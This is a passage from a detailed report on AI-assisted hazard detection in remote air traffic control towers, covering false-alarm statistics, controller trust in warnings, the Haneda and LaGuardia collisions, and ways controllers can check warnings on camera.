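Other systems have made fewer errors in easier conditions. *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, 2025) reports on simulations at DLR in which each controller handled three airfields. In the final runs, with nine controllers, the live word error rate was 10.7%, and the software identified 94.1% of callsigns and 80.7% of commands correctly. These results are for controllers speaking in a simulator, whereas TRUSTY has to understand pilots over the radio. DLR's software also uses surveillance data to predict which callsigns and commands are likely to come next, so it can often identify them correctly even when it gets a word wrong.

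Ohneiser and colleagues also showed that speech recognition can perform badly in a new setting. A model trained on radio traffic from Vienna's approach control had a word error rate of 6.2% on that traffic but 77% on the remote tower recordings, where it recognised only 1.3% of commands. A provider therefore can't assume that a system that works well at one centre will work at another without local training data. The team later reached error rates of 1.8% to 3.2%, but they tested on recordings that were also in the training data, so these figures don't predict how well the system would handle new speech.

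Pilots' speech over real radio is harder to transcribe, but a team at Embry-Riddle, an American aviation university, cut the word error rate on aviation radio from 80% to less than 15%, according to Halldale's *AI system developed to decode aviation radio*. Software can also use the sound along with the transcript. Tanvir, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Textual and Spectral Features for Robust Classification of Pilot Communications*, did this to count take-offs and landings at an American airport that has no control tower. The same approach might help a risk classifier when the transcript is poor.

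### What eight messages can prove

Ahmed and colleagues had 38 messages for the risk classifier. They used 30 for training and 8 for testing, with these results:

| | Labelled high-risk | Labelled low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Actually high-risk | 5 | 1 |
| Actually low-risk | 1 | 1 |

The classifier was right 6 times out of 8, an accuracy of 75%. Precision and recall for high-risk messages were both 5 out of 6, or 83%. The paper says the model found 83.33% of high-risk cases "without missing any", but the model missed one of the six.

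A program that labelled every message high-risk would also have been right 6 times out of 8, without missing any high-risk messages. The test therefore provides no evidence that the classifier is more accurate than such a program.

Even without that comparison, eight messages say very little about how accurate the classifier would be on new ones. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

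[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 8, the interval runs from about 41% to 93%, so the classifier's true accuracy could be below 50% or above 90%. For recall, which is based on only six messages, the interval is about 44% to 97%. The team would need roughly 290 test messages to estimate an accuracy near 75% to within 5 percentage points.

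A radio message the classifier mislabels is usually less dangerous than a vehicle the video system misses, because the controller normally hears the call herself. Radio warnings would matter most when she is busy with another aircraft or, in a multiple remote tower, with another airfield.

### Aimee at Heathrow

Aimee, an AI platform from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies, has had much larger trials on a narrower task. NATS, which owns Searidge, has been testing it at Heathrow, where controllers work in a conventional tower. On 15 to 20 days a year, low cloud covers the top of the 87 m tower while the runways below remain clear, according to NATS's *Challenging our digital tower assumptions* (2019). Controllers then have to rely on radar, which reduces the landing rate by 20%. Aimee is supposed to recover the lost capacity by alerting controllers when an aircraft that has landed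 is off the runway. The controller still decides whether to clear the next aircraft to land.

NATS installed 18 cameras on the tower and another 20 along the airfield, according to Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures at Heathrow* (2020). The airfield cameras matter most for this task because the tower cameras can be in cloud too. Aimee also uses radar. The radar updates once a second and the video 25 times a second, so Aimee takes a first position from the radar and corrects it from the video, as Searidge's Marco Rueckert explains in Wolfe (2020), *How Searidge Uses Artificial Intelligence to Revolutionize Airports, Air Traffic Management*. An aircraft leaving the runway at 15 m/s moves 15 m between radar updates but 0.6 m between video frames.

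Aimee uses image segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a type of object. This suits the task because the runway is clear only when every part of the aircraft has left it, including the tail and wingtips. A rectangular box around an aircraft turning off at an angle contains a lot of empty ground, while a mask made of pixels follows the aircraft's outline. In *Digital Towers and sharing useful information*, Taylor (2024) reports that Searidge used boxes around moving pixels in 2017 but found them less effective for some purposes, and so used masks in a related product that monitors aircraft at their parking stands.

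Errors also have different consequences than they do in TRUSTY. A hazard detector that misses a truck gives no warning, just as when the runway is clear. If Aimee fails to detect that an aircraft has left, the controller gets no runway-clear signal and the next landing may be delayed. Aimee's design is safer in one respect, because a crashed program or dead camera also produces no signal, which leads to caution. But if Aimee signals that the runway is clear while part of an aircraft is still on it, the error directly encourages the controller to clear the next landing.

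NATS and Searidge have described the trials in several places without giving an error rate. NATS announced in 2019 that Aimee would study more than 50,000 arrivals in non-operational trials. Andy Taylor, who leads NATS's digital tower work, told Avionics International in March 2020 that his team had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals and that "the results are good". Three months later, Wolfe reported a three-month trial with 50,000 aircraft movements. The closest thing to a performance figure is Taylor's statement in Future Airport, a trade magazine, that better information improves the accuracy of decisions by 14%. The magazine doesn't explain what was measured, and the figure isn't specific to the runway-clear signal.

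A trial of this size could provide strong evidence if NATS published the errors. If Aimee had made no mistakes in 50,000 landings, its true error rate would probably be below 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000 (the upper 95% limit after *n* error-free cases is roughly 3/*n*). Twenty cloudy days a year with 600 landings each would be 12,000 landings, so even an error-free trial could not rule out a wrong signal about every 17 months.

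When the tower is in cloud, cameras near the ground may still have a good view. But fog on the runway affects the cameras too, and in 2020 NATS had not yet tested how Aimee performed in it. Taylor hoped the system would work with a runway visual range as low as 75 m. In 2025, Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* still described Aimee as under test at Heathrow. By then the platform could also use transcribed speech from pilots.

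NATS trains its models on archived data and then deploys them in a "closed" form, which means they don't learn while in service, Taylor told Future Airport. The model in the tower is therefore the one that engineers tested, and a controller's experience of its strengths and weaknesses stays relevant. But a closed model can't adapt when a new aircraft type arrives or construction changes the background, so its performance can get worse until engineers retrain and retest it.

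Other developers have published even less. Frequentis, an Austrian supplier of air traffic control systems, worked with the Austrian Institute of Technology and Graz University of Technology on the SAFER project to improve object detection for remote towers. The project ran from 2022 to 2025, according to Graz University of Technology's *SAFER*. Frequentis' *Successful Pilot Project with Responsible Annotation Services* says the new model "significantly outperformed comparable approaches", but it doesn't name those approaches or give any figures.

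### Where the chain breaks

TRUSTY's filters remove an object completely if it fails any of the three checks. A controller who sees no box around a dark shape therefore can't tell whether the detector missed it, gave it a low score, assigned it to a class that isn't on the list or placed it outside the zones, though these failures have different causes.

**Small and hidden objects.** Detectors, like people, need enough pixels. *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera Array* (2026) compared detections from a network of infrared cameras that watch the whole sky with the positions that aircraft transmitted, so it could also count the aircraft that the cameras missed. The system identified half of the aircraft whose wingspan covered about 1.8 pixels, and very few below 1 pixel. If the same limit applied to an airfield camera with 1.25 arcminutes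 per pixel, a bird 0.3 m across would have to be within about 460 m to have at least an even chance of being identified. Grass and concrete are more cluttered backgrounds than the sky, so the real limit may well be closer.

The software can also throw away detail that the camera recorded. YOLO detectors commonly shrink each picture to 640 pixels across to save computing time. A vehicle that is 11 pixels wide in a 3,840-pixel picture is then less than 2 pixels wide. Engineers can avoid this by cutting the picture into tiles and searching each at full resolution, but this takes more computing power. Ahmed and colleagues do not report which picture size they used. A vehicle behind a hangar is invisible to the camera at any resolution, and a half-hidden one may be hard to classify.

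**Unfamiliar classes.** An open vocabulary makes it easy to add "drone" to the list, but the detector may still not recognise a drone from 800 m. Somebody also has to think of the word in advance. Ahmed and colleagues mention debris as a runway hazard, but none of their example rules covers it, and debris can be almost anything, from a strip of tyre to a lost panel. The detector could also mislabel a truck as an aeroplane. The rules for aircraft would then apply, and the truck would get a green box if it were moving on the runway.

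The zones are drawn on a flat picture, so a small drawing error can be a large one on the ground. From a 20 m mast, one pixel covers about 18 m of ground at a distance of 1 km, so a 45 m wide runway that crosses the view is only 2.5 pixels deep. If the camera tilts by a twentieth of a degree after the engineer has drawn the zones, the runway zone moves by about the width of the runway.

The published algorithm also doesn't specify which part of the box has to be in the zone, and this affects whether an alarm is correct. A truck 2 m tall at 1 km is about 5.5 pixels high, more than twice the depth of the runway in the picture. If it is waiting safely 40 m short of the runway, the centre of its box can still fall inside the runway zone and cause a false alarm. Using the bottom of the box is better because the wheels touch the ground there, but an error of one pixel still shifts the truck's estimated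 position by 18 m. The rule for birds at the runway threshold is even harder to apply, because a single camera can't measure a flying bird's distance.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold makes it report more faint objects, but also more shadows and reflections. Raising it reduces both. The best setting in daylight may be wrong at dusk.

Time limits involve a similar trade-off. TRUSTY draws a red box around an aircraft stopped on the runway only after a set number of seconds, which the paper does not specify. If the limit were 30 seconds, an aircraft that had waited 40 seconds for take-off clearance would get a red box even if nothing was wrong. An aircraft that had broken down would get no box for the first 30 seconds, in which time another aircraft landing at 70 m/s would travel 2.1 km. If the software briefly loses track of the stopped aircraft and treats it as a new object, the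 count may start again.

If speech recognition software gets a callsign wrong, the system can attach a correct warning to the wrong aircraft. In DLR's live simulation, the software got 2.2% of callsigns wrong. In a multiple remote tower, this error could also direct the controller's attention to the wrong airfield.

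## False alarms, missed hazards and how controllers respond

Whatever confidence threshold engineers choose, a warning system has four possible outcomes. It can warn of a real hazard (a hit), fail to warn of one (a missed hazard), warn when there is no hazard (a false alarm), or give no warning when there is no hazard (a correct silence). Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed hazards but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

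### Why most warnings of rare hazards are false

Suppose that one in 1,000 aircraft movements involves a hazard, and that the system detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other movements. (These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real system.) In 100,000 movements there are 100 hazards, of which the system detects 95. It also gives 999 false alarms, 1% of the other 99,900 movements. Only 95 of its 1,094 warnings are true, or about 9%. In general,

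share of warnings that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of movements with a hazard, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, about 49% of warnings are true.

Engineers can't get this improvement just by raising the threshold, because the detector would then miss more hazards. How many more depends on how well it separates hazards from harmless scenes. If its scores for hazards and for harmless scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% also cuts detection from 95% to 81%. The table shows the results for 100,000 movements with 100 hazards.

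| Illustrative system | Hits | Missed hazards | False alarms | Correct silences | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 94,905 | 2% |
| Middle threshold | 95 | 5 | 999 | 98,901 | 9% |
| High threshold | 81 | 19 | 100 | 99,800 | 45% |
| Better detector | 95 | 5 | 100 | 99,800 | 49% |

The first three rows show the same detector at different thresholds. The last row requires a detector that separates the two kinds of scene better, perhaps with sharper cameras or a second sensor.

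At an airfield with 30 movements a day, the middle threshold gives about two false alarms a week and a true warning less than once a month. A controller could easily check that many. At an airport with 1,300 movements a day, it gives 13 false alarms a day. Serious hazards are probably much rarer than one in 1,000 movements. If they occurred once in 100,000 movements, only about one warning in 1,000 would be correct.

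The middle threshold produces 10.5 false alarms for every hit, so sending the aircraft around is still worthwhile if ignoring a real hazard would be more than 10.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary go-around. A collision easily meets that test, but people don't always respond to warnings this way.

### How false alarms and missed hazards change behaviour

False alarms should weaken controllers' compliance with warnings because they make warnings less informative, while missed hazards should weaken reliance on silence because they make silence less informative. At the middle threshold, 9% of warnings are true, compared with 49% for the better detector. Silence is almost equally informative in both cases, since each system misses five hazards in about 99,000 silences. A controller who knew these figures would comply less readily with the first system's warnings but rely equally on the silence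 of both.

Experiments support this only in part. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, technical report 2006, journal article 2007), students did a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. When the aid missed failures, only the students' reliance on it fell, as the theory predicts. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

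In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler varied how often warnings were right and how often silence was right. People's choices and response times both showed that compliance depended only on the accuracy of the warnings, while reliance depended on the accuracy of both warnings and silence. In another laboratory task, with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms and misses each weakened both behaviours, but false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

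The division is therefore a tendency, and false alarms affect both sides of it more consistently than misses do. One likely reason is that people notice every false alarm, because it interrupts them, and then conclude that the whole system is poor. They may never learn of a missed hazard that caused no harm.

Lower reliance can help controllers catch hazards that the system misses. A controller who doubts that the runway is clear when there is no warning may scan it more often herself. But she then has less attention for other work, and the system saves her little effort.

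The participants in these experiments weren't controllers, and a student who ignores a warning in a laboratory doesn't risk anyone's life. Student pilots behaved similarly in a task closer to aviation. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), they did a tracking task that stood in for flying while a cockpit display warned them of other aircraft. As false alarms became more common, the students complied with the warnings less and did better at tracking, apparently because they had shifted their attention to it.

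### Conflict warnings at en-route centres

Controllers at work may respond differently. En-route controllers use radar to guide aircraft between airports, and their software gives a conflict warning when two aircraft appear likely to pass too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these warnings in the United States. They checked whether each warning was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response and how quickly, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the required separation.

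In all, 47% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alarms did not ignore true warnings more often, respond to them more slowly or have more losses of separation. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the warning appeared.

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports that 28% to 58% of warnings were false, depending on the centre. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more warnings without a response, but there was no sign that these were true warnings. The researchers had expected a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to true warnings after too many false ones.

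This is good evidence that controllers can keep traffic apart despite many false alarms, but weaker evidence that they would believe a true warning about a conflict they had overlooked. The sample probably contained few such cases, because controllers usually saw the conflict first. Radar tracks also don't show whether a controller who didn't act had ignored the warning or had checked it and rightly decided to do nothing.

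The field and laboratory results contradict each other less than they appear to, because the conditions differed. At the centres, controllers were already watching the traffic that the software monitored, and a conflict usually takes minutes to develop. About half of the warnings were true. In the experiments, participants had to divide their attention between two tasks and depended more on the aid. A controller in a remote tower could be in either position. She may have been watching a truck approach the runway for a minute before the warning, or looking at another part of the airfield.

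Other estimates of false alarms are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict warnings and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. At terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. But the study identified nuisance warnings using how long each warning lasted and whether and when the controller responded, so a true warning that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. The figures therefore can't show whether controllers were right to ignore warnings.

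The most extreme case comes from a centre in West Africa, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict warnings from an 11-month period to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is about one false alarm a day and one true warning every five or six months. The paper argues that controllers may come to disregard such a system, particularly if different types of warning share one sound. False conflict warnings could then make them less likely to respond to a true warning that an aircraft is too low.

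### The warning at Haneda

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport hit a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 that had stopped on the runway in the dark. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped. The Coast Guard crew had probably mistaken an instruction to taxi to the holding point for permission to enter the runway.

Haneda has a conventional tower, and its runway warning system used radar and transponder signals instead of AI and video. It gave a warning more than a minute before the collision, but none of the controllers acted on it. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives the sequence:

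| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:46:11 | A radar controller asks the tower controller to accept closer spacing between arrivals |
| 17:46:13 | The Dash 8 passes the holding point |
| 17:46:20 | The warning appears |
| 17:47:12 | A second radar controller asks the tower controller what is happening with the Airbus |
| 17:47:27 | The aircraft collide |
| 17:47:28 | The warning ends |

The warning lasted 68 seconds and made no sound. The runway turned yellow on the screens that show ground traffic, and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour. The tower had 14 displays that could show these warnings, including a large monitor above one of the desks.

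The tower controller was responsible for five aircraft and was watching two others. To answer the request about spacing, the controller looked away from the window to check the ground traffic screen for waiting departures. While the controller was checking, the Dash 8 entered the runway. The controller then looked back at the Airbus, but also noticed an aircraft stopped behind another on a taxiway. This reminded the controller of an incident six months earlier, when one airliner's wingtip had touched another's tail, and the controller considered moving the front aircraft forward.

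The second radar controller had noticed the Dash 8 on a display of the airport surface and expected the Airbus to go around. But the tower controller saw a normal approach and didn't understand the question. Attention then stayed on the Airbus, because the plan was to send the Dash 8 onto the runway as soon as the Airbus had passed.

The controllers had little confidence in the warning system. The tower controller told investigators that it was hard to rely on because it sometimes gave warnings when there was no conflict on the runway, and because it had no sound. The ground controller thought it often gave warnings that had nothing to do with the real situation. A third controller, who coordinated the tower's work, did not normally expect to act on a warning. None of the three remembered seeing this warning.

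Some of the false alarms came from safety margins in the design. The system allowed for errors in measured positions and for the distance between an aircraft's nose and its transponder antenna, so it could warn when no aircraft was in the wrong place. It could also warn when two aircraft were using the runway at once but normal procedures kept them safe. The tower had no rules on how to respond to a warning and no formal training on the system, and controllers had received no material explaining how it worked.

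The controllers said they did not notice the warning. If so, they never had to decide whether to believe it, and this was not a simple case of crying wolf. Distrust may still have contributed, because people rarely look at a display they expect to be useless, but the lack of sound and the competing tasks would also explain the failure. The controllers gave their opinions of the system after the accident, so those opinions can't show how much attention they paid to it beforehand.

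The Japan Transport Safety Board lists the unnoticed warning, the missing rules and training, and the purely visual display as likely factors, but it has not yet determined how much each contributed. In its second progress report on the accident (2025), the board adds that Japan had introduced an earlier conflict warning in a similar way. After a near-collision in 2001, investigators found that controllers had no rules for responding to that warning and had not learned when it could fail. The board is examining whether the aviation authority evaluated the Haneda system after introducing it and listened to the controllers who used it. Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), a paper for a September conference, says the investigation is still open.

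### Missed hazards and timely warnings

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. The collision killed two people and injured 39, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents in the United States.)

At LaGuardia, which also has a conventional tower, the surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, gave no warning. A controller had cleared the jet to land and the truck to cross, then told the truck several times to stop, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. ASDE-X could not reliably track the seven emergency vehicles because they had no transponders. In May 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration had urged airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer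 (2026).

A warning might not have prevented the collision, because the truck entered the runway less than 20 seconds before impact. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that investigators needed to do more work to find out whether it would have. The controller noticed the danger without a warning, though too late, so the accident isn't evidence that the controller relied too much on the system when it gave no warning. Video detection doesn't depend on transponders, so it could help with this type of missed hazard if it can pick out a truck at night.

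ASDE-X has also worked as intended. At New York's JFK airport in 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway without permission while a Delta Boeing 737 was taking off. ASDE-X gave audible and visual warnings, and five seconds later the controller cancelled the take-off, according to the NTSB. The Delta aircraft had reached 121 mph but slowed down in time.

In another case, a controller cleared an airliner for take-off while a smaller aircraft was less than a mile from landing on a different runway. The NTSB found that an ASDE-X warning 29 seconds later drew the tower team's attention to the conflict.

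In these two cases, controllers at conventional towers acted on warnings that included sound. Sound may not explain the whole difference from Haneda, because procedures, training and the record of false alarms may also have differed. But the cases show that a late warning can be useful if a controller notices it and knows what to do.

False alarms can also cause trouble directly. On 20 June 2026, an erroneous warning light slowed a take-off at Boston. The controller then forgot which aircraft he had cleared, and two aircraft nearly collided, according to Aaron Cooper's CNN report *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*.

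### Designing warnings that controllers act on

A colour change works only if the controller is looking at it, so an urgent runway warning should also have a sound. On a wide panorama, a controller could overlook the TRUSTY prototype's red box, as the Haneda controllers overlooked the yellow runway, especially if she were busy with a second airfield.

Japan added a sound to its runway warnings at major airports on 31 October 2024. The transport ministry planned to withdraw the staff who had watched the radar displays full time since the accident, according to its notice on strengthening the system (2024). This reduced the number of staff needed but made it more important that controllers respond to the warning. Japan later assigned 56 controllers to a new coordinating role at seven airports, partly to improve situation awareness.

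A sound warning interrupts the controller even when it is false. Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence that sound warnings pulled student pilots away from their main task as false alarms increased. Adding a sound to every warning may therefore make a system with many false alarms more disruptive without making it more useful.

One way to limit this is to grade the warnings, with a quiet signal for a possible problem and a loud one for immediate danger. Chitose, a Japanese airport where the defence ministry runs the tower, has had three warning sounds for different levels of risk since 2013. The transport ministry first added one sound, then a separate display and alarm for imminent danger, according to its progress list on the Haneda measures.

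Graded warnings need careful design. Suppose the illustrative system gives a quiet caution at the middle threshold and a loud alarm at the high one. Of its 1,094 warnings, 181 would be loud alarms, and 45% of those would be true. The other 913 would be quiet cautions, of which only 14, or 1.5%, would be true. Controllers would have good reason to ignore the cautions, even though 14 real hazards would trigger nothing stronger.

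Grading warnings by the time left to act may work better. A truck near the runway could trigger a quiet caution while the next arrival is far away and a loud alarm if it is still there when the aircraft is close. More levels are not necessarily better, though. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two.

Engineers should set warning thresholds together with the controllers who will use the system. Controllers know which routine situations at their airfield the software may flag as dangerous, such as an approved runway inspection. The system can often avoid these false alarms, without missing more hazards, by checking what the controller has already authorised. Japan's ministry planned detailed adjustments at each airport before starting its second stage, according to the December 2024 version of the list.

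Controllers should not choose the threshold alone. They experience every false alarm but rarely see a missed hazard, so they may set it too high. It would be fairer to use recordings from their own airfield to show them how many false alarms each setting would produce per week and which hazards it would miss. Controllers and safety staff could then agree on a setting and on what a controller must do when a warning sounds. None of the accidents or experiments tested this approach, so the argument for it is based on the problems at Haneda.

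Once the system is in use, the provider can log each warning and ask controllers whether it was true. This gives the share of warnings that are true at that site, which controllers need to know to match their trust to the system's performance. But a log of warnings doesn't include the hazards the system missed. To measure how often that happens, the provider has to test the system, for instance by driving a vehicle onto a closed runway at dusk.

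## Checking a warning without a window

A controller in a conventional tower can check a doubtful warning by looking out of the window. In a remote tower, she checks it on a screen, which often shows the same camera image that the software used. If a water droplet on the lens makes a dark smudge over the runway in that image, the software may classify the smudge as an animal, and the controller may make the same mistake. Her agreement would not independently confirm the warning, because both judgments rely on the same image.

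How easily a controller can spot a mistaken warning on camera depends on what caused it. Faults in the lens, exposure or data link can lead both the software and the controller to the same mistake. Faults in the software leave the picture intact, so if the software labels a gull as a drone, the controller can often see the error. The camera's position can also cause errors. From a 20 m mast, it is hard for either the software or a person to tell whether a distant truck is on the runway or just short of it, even when the picture is good.

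A frozen image is the extreme case. A nine-member panel considered it in the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) for Non-Federal Applications* (2021), which covers single-runway airports. In the panel's scenario, one aircraft is about to land and another is waiting beside the runway with a take-off clearance. The picture freezes, so the waiting aircraft appears to stay still while it rolls onto the runway. All but one member rated the hazard "Major".

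The panel expected controllers to notice a frozen picture fairly soon because the airfield sound, radio calls or a neighbouring screen would not match it. It thought a freeze would be harder to notice in dim light and easier at busy airports, where traffic moves across the screens almost continuously. The assessment left optional functions, such as tracking boxes, for later certification, so it did not examine what happens when warning software and a controller both depend on the faulty image.

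### What a second look is worth

The illustrative system with the middle threshold gave 1,094 warnings, of which 95, or about 9%, were true. Suppose that the controller checks each one on the screen. She sees a hazard in 90% of the true cases and mistakenly sees one in 5% of the false cases. (These figures are also illustrative.) She confirms 85.5 true warnings and about 50 false ones, so the chance that a confirmed warning is true is

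85.5 / (85.5 + 50) ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that glare causes many of the false alarms and also fools the controller in half of them. She still confirms 85.5 true warnings, but also about 500 false ones. The chance is now

85.5 / (85.5 + 499.5) ≈ 15%.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows why the difference is so large:

odds after the look = odds before × (chance of seeing a hazard if there is one / chance of seeing one if there is none)

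The ratio in brackets is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in the clear picture and 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8 in glare. At a ratio of 1, looking at the picture would not help the controller judge whether the warning is correct.

The 5% must be the controllers' error rate on scenes that have already set off a false alarm. These tend to be unusual pictures, with long shadows or reflections, and the error rate on them could be much higher than on ordinary pictures of an empty runway. A 5% error rate on ordinary pictures therefore wouldn't show that controllers' checks were reliable. To measure the relevant rate, a provider would have to show controllers the system's own false alarms.

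A second look at the same picture adds almost nothing, because the glare is still there. A source that glare doesn't affect, with the same 90% and 5% rates, would raise the chance from 15% to about 75%. Using that source alone, without looking at the screen, would give 63%. A controller who knows that the sun is in the camera should therefore check the other source if she has time for only one check.

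Shared faults also weaken the protection against missed hazards. The illustrative system misses 5 hazards in 100. If the controller found 90% of those by scanning the screens herself, both would miss only 0.5 in 100. If the conditions that hid them from the software also hid half of them from her, both would miss 2.5. In these cases, no warning prompts her to check another source.

### Other sources of confirmation

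The times in this table are rough estimates for a controller who has the source at her desk.

| Source | What it can confirm | Time | At small airfields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom camera | What the object is | 5–10 s | Usually |
| Fixed camera elsewhere on the airfield | Whether the object is there and whether it is on the runway | 2–5 s | Sometimes |
| Infrared camera | A warm animal, person or engine | 2–5 s | Sometimes |
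| Surface radar | That a large object is there, and where | 1–3 s | Rarely |
| Transponder positions | Which aircraft or vehicle it is, and where | 1–3 s | Sometimes, and only for equipped traffic |
| Radio call | Where a pilot or driver believes they are | 5–15 s | Yes |
| Airfield staff | Almost anything, including debris | Seconds to minutes | When on duty |

A zoom camera has its own lens and sensor, so a droplet on the panorama camera doesn't affect it. But it may stand on the same mast, face the same sun and use the same data link. A camera across the airfield is a better check, especially of whether a truck has crossed the runway edge. According to International Airport Review, the remote tower in Jersey has two steerable zoom cameras, so a controller can check a warning with one while the other follows an aircraft.

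Radar and transponders work in glare and darkness, but small airfields often lack a system to display their data. The FAA assessment assumed a "visual-only" tower with no surveillance source. It predates the two digital towers now operating in Florida and Alaska, which *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* (Ryan, 2026) describes as part of a newly approved programme. Those towers may have different equipment from the one assumed in the assessment.

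Few American airports, even large ones, have surface detection that combines radar with transponder data. LaGuardia is one of 35 that have ASDE-X (Fortune, 2026). Newark received new surface radar in August 2026 to replace 30-year-old technology (Revell, 2026). The international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA, 2025) wants adequate surveillance equipment to be a minimum requirement for every digital tower. That would give controllers an independent way to check warnings, but it would also reduce the savings that attract small airfields to remote towers.

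Radar has limits too. At LaGuardia, the system could not relate the fire truck's track to the jet's, according to the investigators' report quoted by FOD News. Radar is also not an independent check if the warning software already uses it. Aimee at Heathrow combines radar and video, so a radar error could produce a wrong signal and then appear to confirm it when the controller checks the radar.

A radio call works at any airfield and doesn't depend on the cameras, but it can't confirm a deer or a piece of tyre, and a lost driver may mistakenly report being on a taxiway. The controller also needs to know whom to call. A firefighter in the LaGuardia truck heard the controller say "stop, stop, stop" but did not know whom the controller meant until the next call named Truck 1, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the software has only put a red box around an unidentified vehicle,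 the controller may do better to call the landing aircraft, whose callsign she knows.

Pilots and airfield staff can also see hazards for themselves. The FAA assessment lists their duties to look out for other traffic and to report wildlife and other dangers. But some members of its panel feared pilots would assume the tower had a correct picture and follow the controller's instructions until the last possible moment. When a pilot reports no hazard, that is therefore only weak evidence that the runway is clear.

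The FAA also requires remote towers to relay airfield sound, but its panel rated the loss of sound "Minimal", the lowest severity it used, because controllers can work without it. That rating is reasonable for routine traffic, but when the picture freezes, the sound of an engine may be one of the few signs that something is moving.

Less is known about how remote controllers divide their attention among these sources. *How Much is too Much on Monitoring Tasks* (2018) used eye-tracking in 32 scenarios in which one controller handled several airports, and found that scan patterns varied with the task. *An eye catcher in the ATC domain*, from DLR, recorded where professional controllers looked in a similar simulation, but its results were only descriptive. Neither study was designed to measure how controllers verify a warning. An experiment could test this by giving controllers true and false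 warnings, some with a fault in the picture, and recording which source they looked at next.

Safety analysts have had little experience to draw on either. *Validation of an Empiric Method for Safety Assessment of Multi Remote Tower* (Meyer, Peukert and colleagues, 2019) noted that hazard identification for multiple remote towers was still hypothetical because nobody had yet operated one.

### Twenty-six seconds

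An aircraft at 140 knots covers one nautical mile in 25.7 seconds. If a warning sounds when an arrival is one nautical mile from the threshold, the controller has to notice it, check it, decide what to do and tell the pilot, and the pilot has to respond, all within those 25.7 seconds.

*Runway Safety Alerts* (van Es, 2015) reports simulations by MITRE, an American research organisation, in which tower controllers took an average of 4.6 seconds to respond to a runway warning, and at most 8.1 seconds. Pilots began to act an average of 2.3 seconds after the controller started speaking, and at most 5.3 seconds after.

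MITRE measured the controller's first three steps together, so the table's division of them is illustrative. The time the aircraft takes to stop descending is an assumption.

| Step | Average case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the warning | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Checking it | 2.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Deciding | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Speaking, until the pilot starts to act | 2.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Aircraft stops descending | 5.0 s | 8.0 s |
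| Total | 11.9 s | 21.4 s |
| Left from 25.7 s | 13.8 s | 4.3 s |

In the average case, the controller has almost 14 seconds to spare for a more careful check. At Erfurt, controllers took an average of 9.2 seconds to answer the landing gear question by video, mostly with the zoom camera, so one such check would fit in the average case but not in the slow one. The steps are unlikely to all be this slow at once, but controllers may also have reacted faster in the simulation than they would in real work, because they were more or less prepared for a warning.

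If the aircraft is only half a mile away, it arrives in 12.9 seconds, which leaves one second in the average case. Warnings can come this late. Sammut and Zammit Mangion explain in *Runway Conflict Alerting During Take-Off and Landing* that when an aircraft enters an active runway from a taxiway, a system can flag the conflict only once the aircraft has crossed the holding line, because until then it looks like any other aircraft waiting its turn.

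An incident at Zurich, a conventional tower, shows how checking a warning can use up the time available to act on it. In March 2011, a controller cleared two Airbus A320s to take off on crossing runways. The warning system detected the conflict, but the controller had forgotten the first aircraft and assumed that a vehicle had caused a false alarm. According to van Es, the controller looked for a vehicle near the runways and for an aircraft landing, and only then realised that two aircraft were taking off. The controller gave the instruction to stop nine seconds after the warning. By then, one crew had seen the other aircraft and begun to brake.

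Nine seconds is within the range MITRE measured, so the Zurich controller was not unusually slow. A remote tower controller would have to make the same search on a compressed panorama and might also have to steer a camera.
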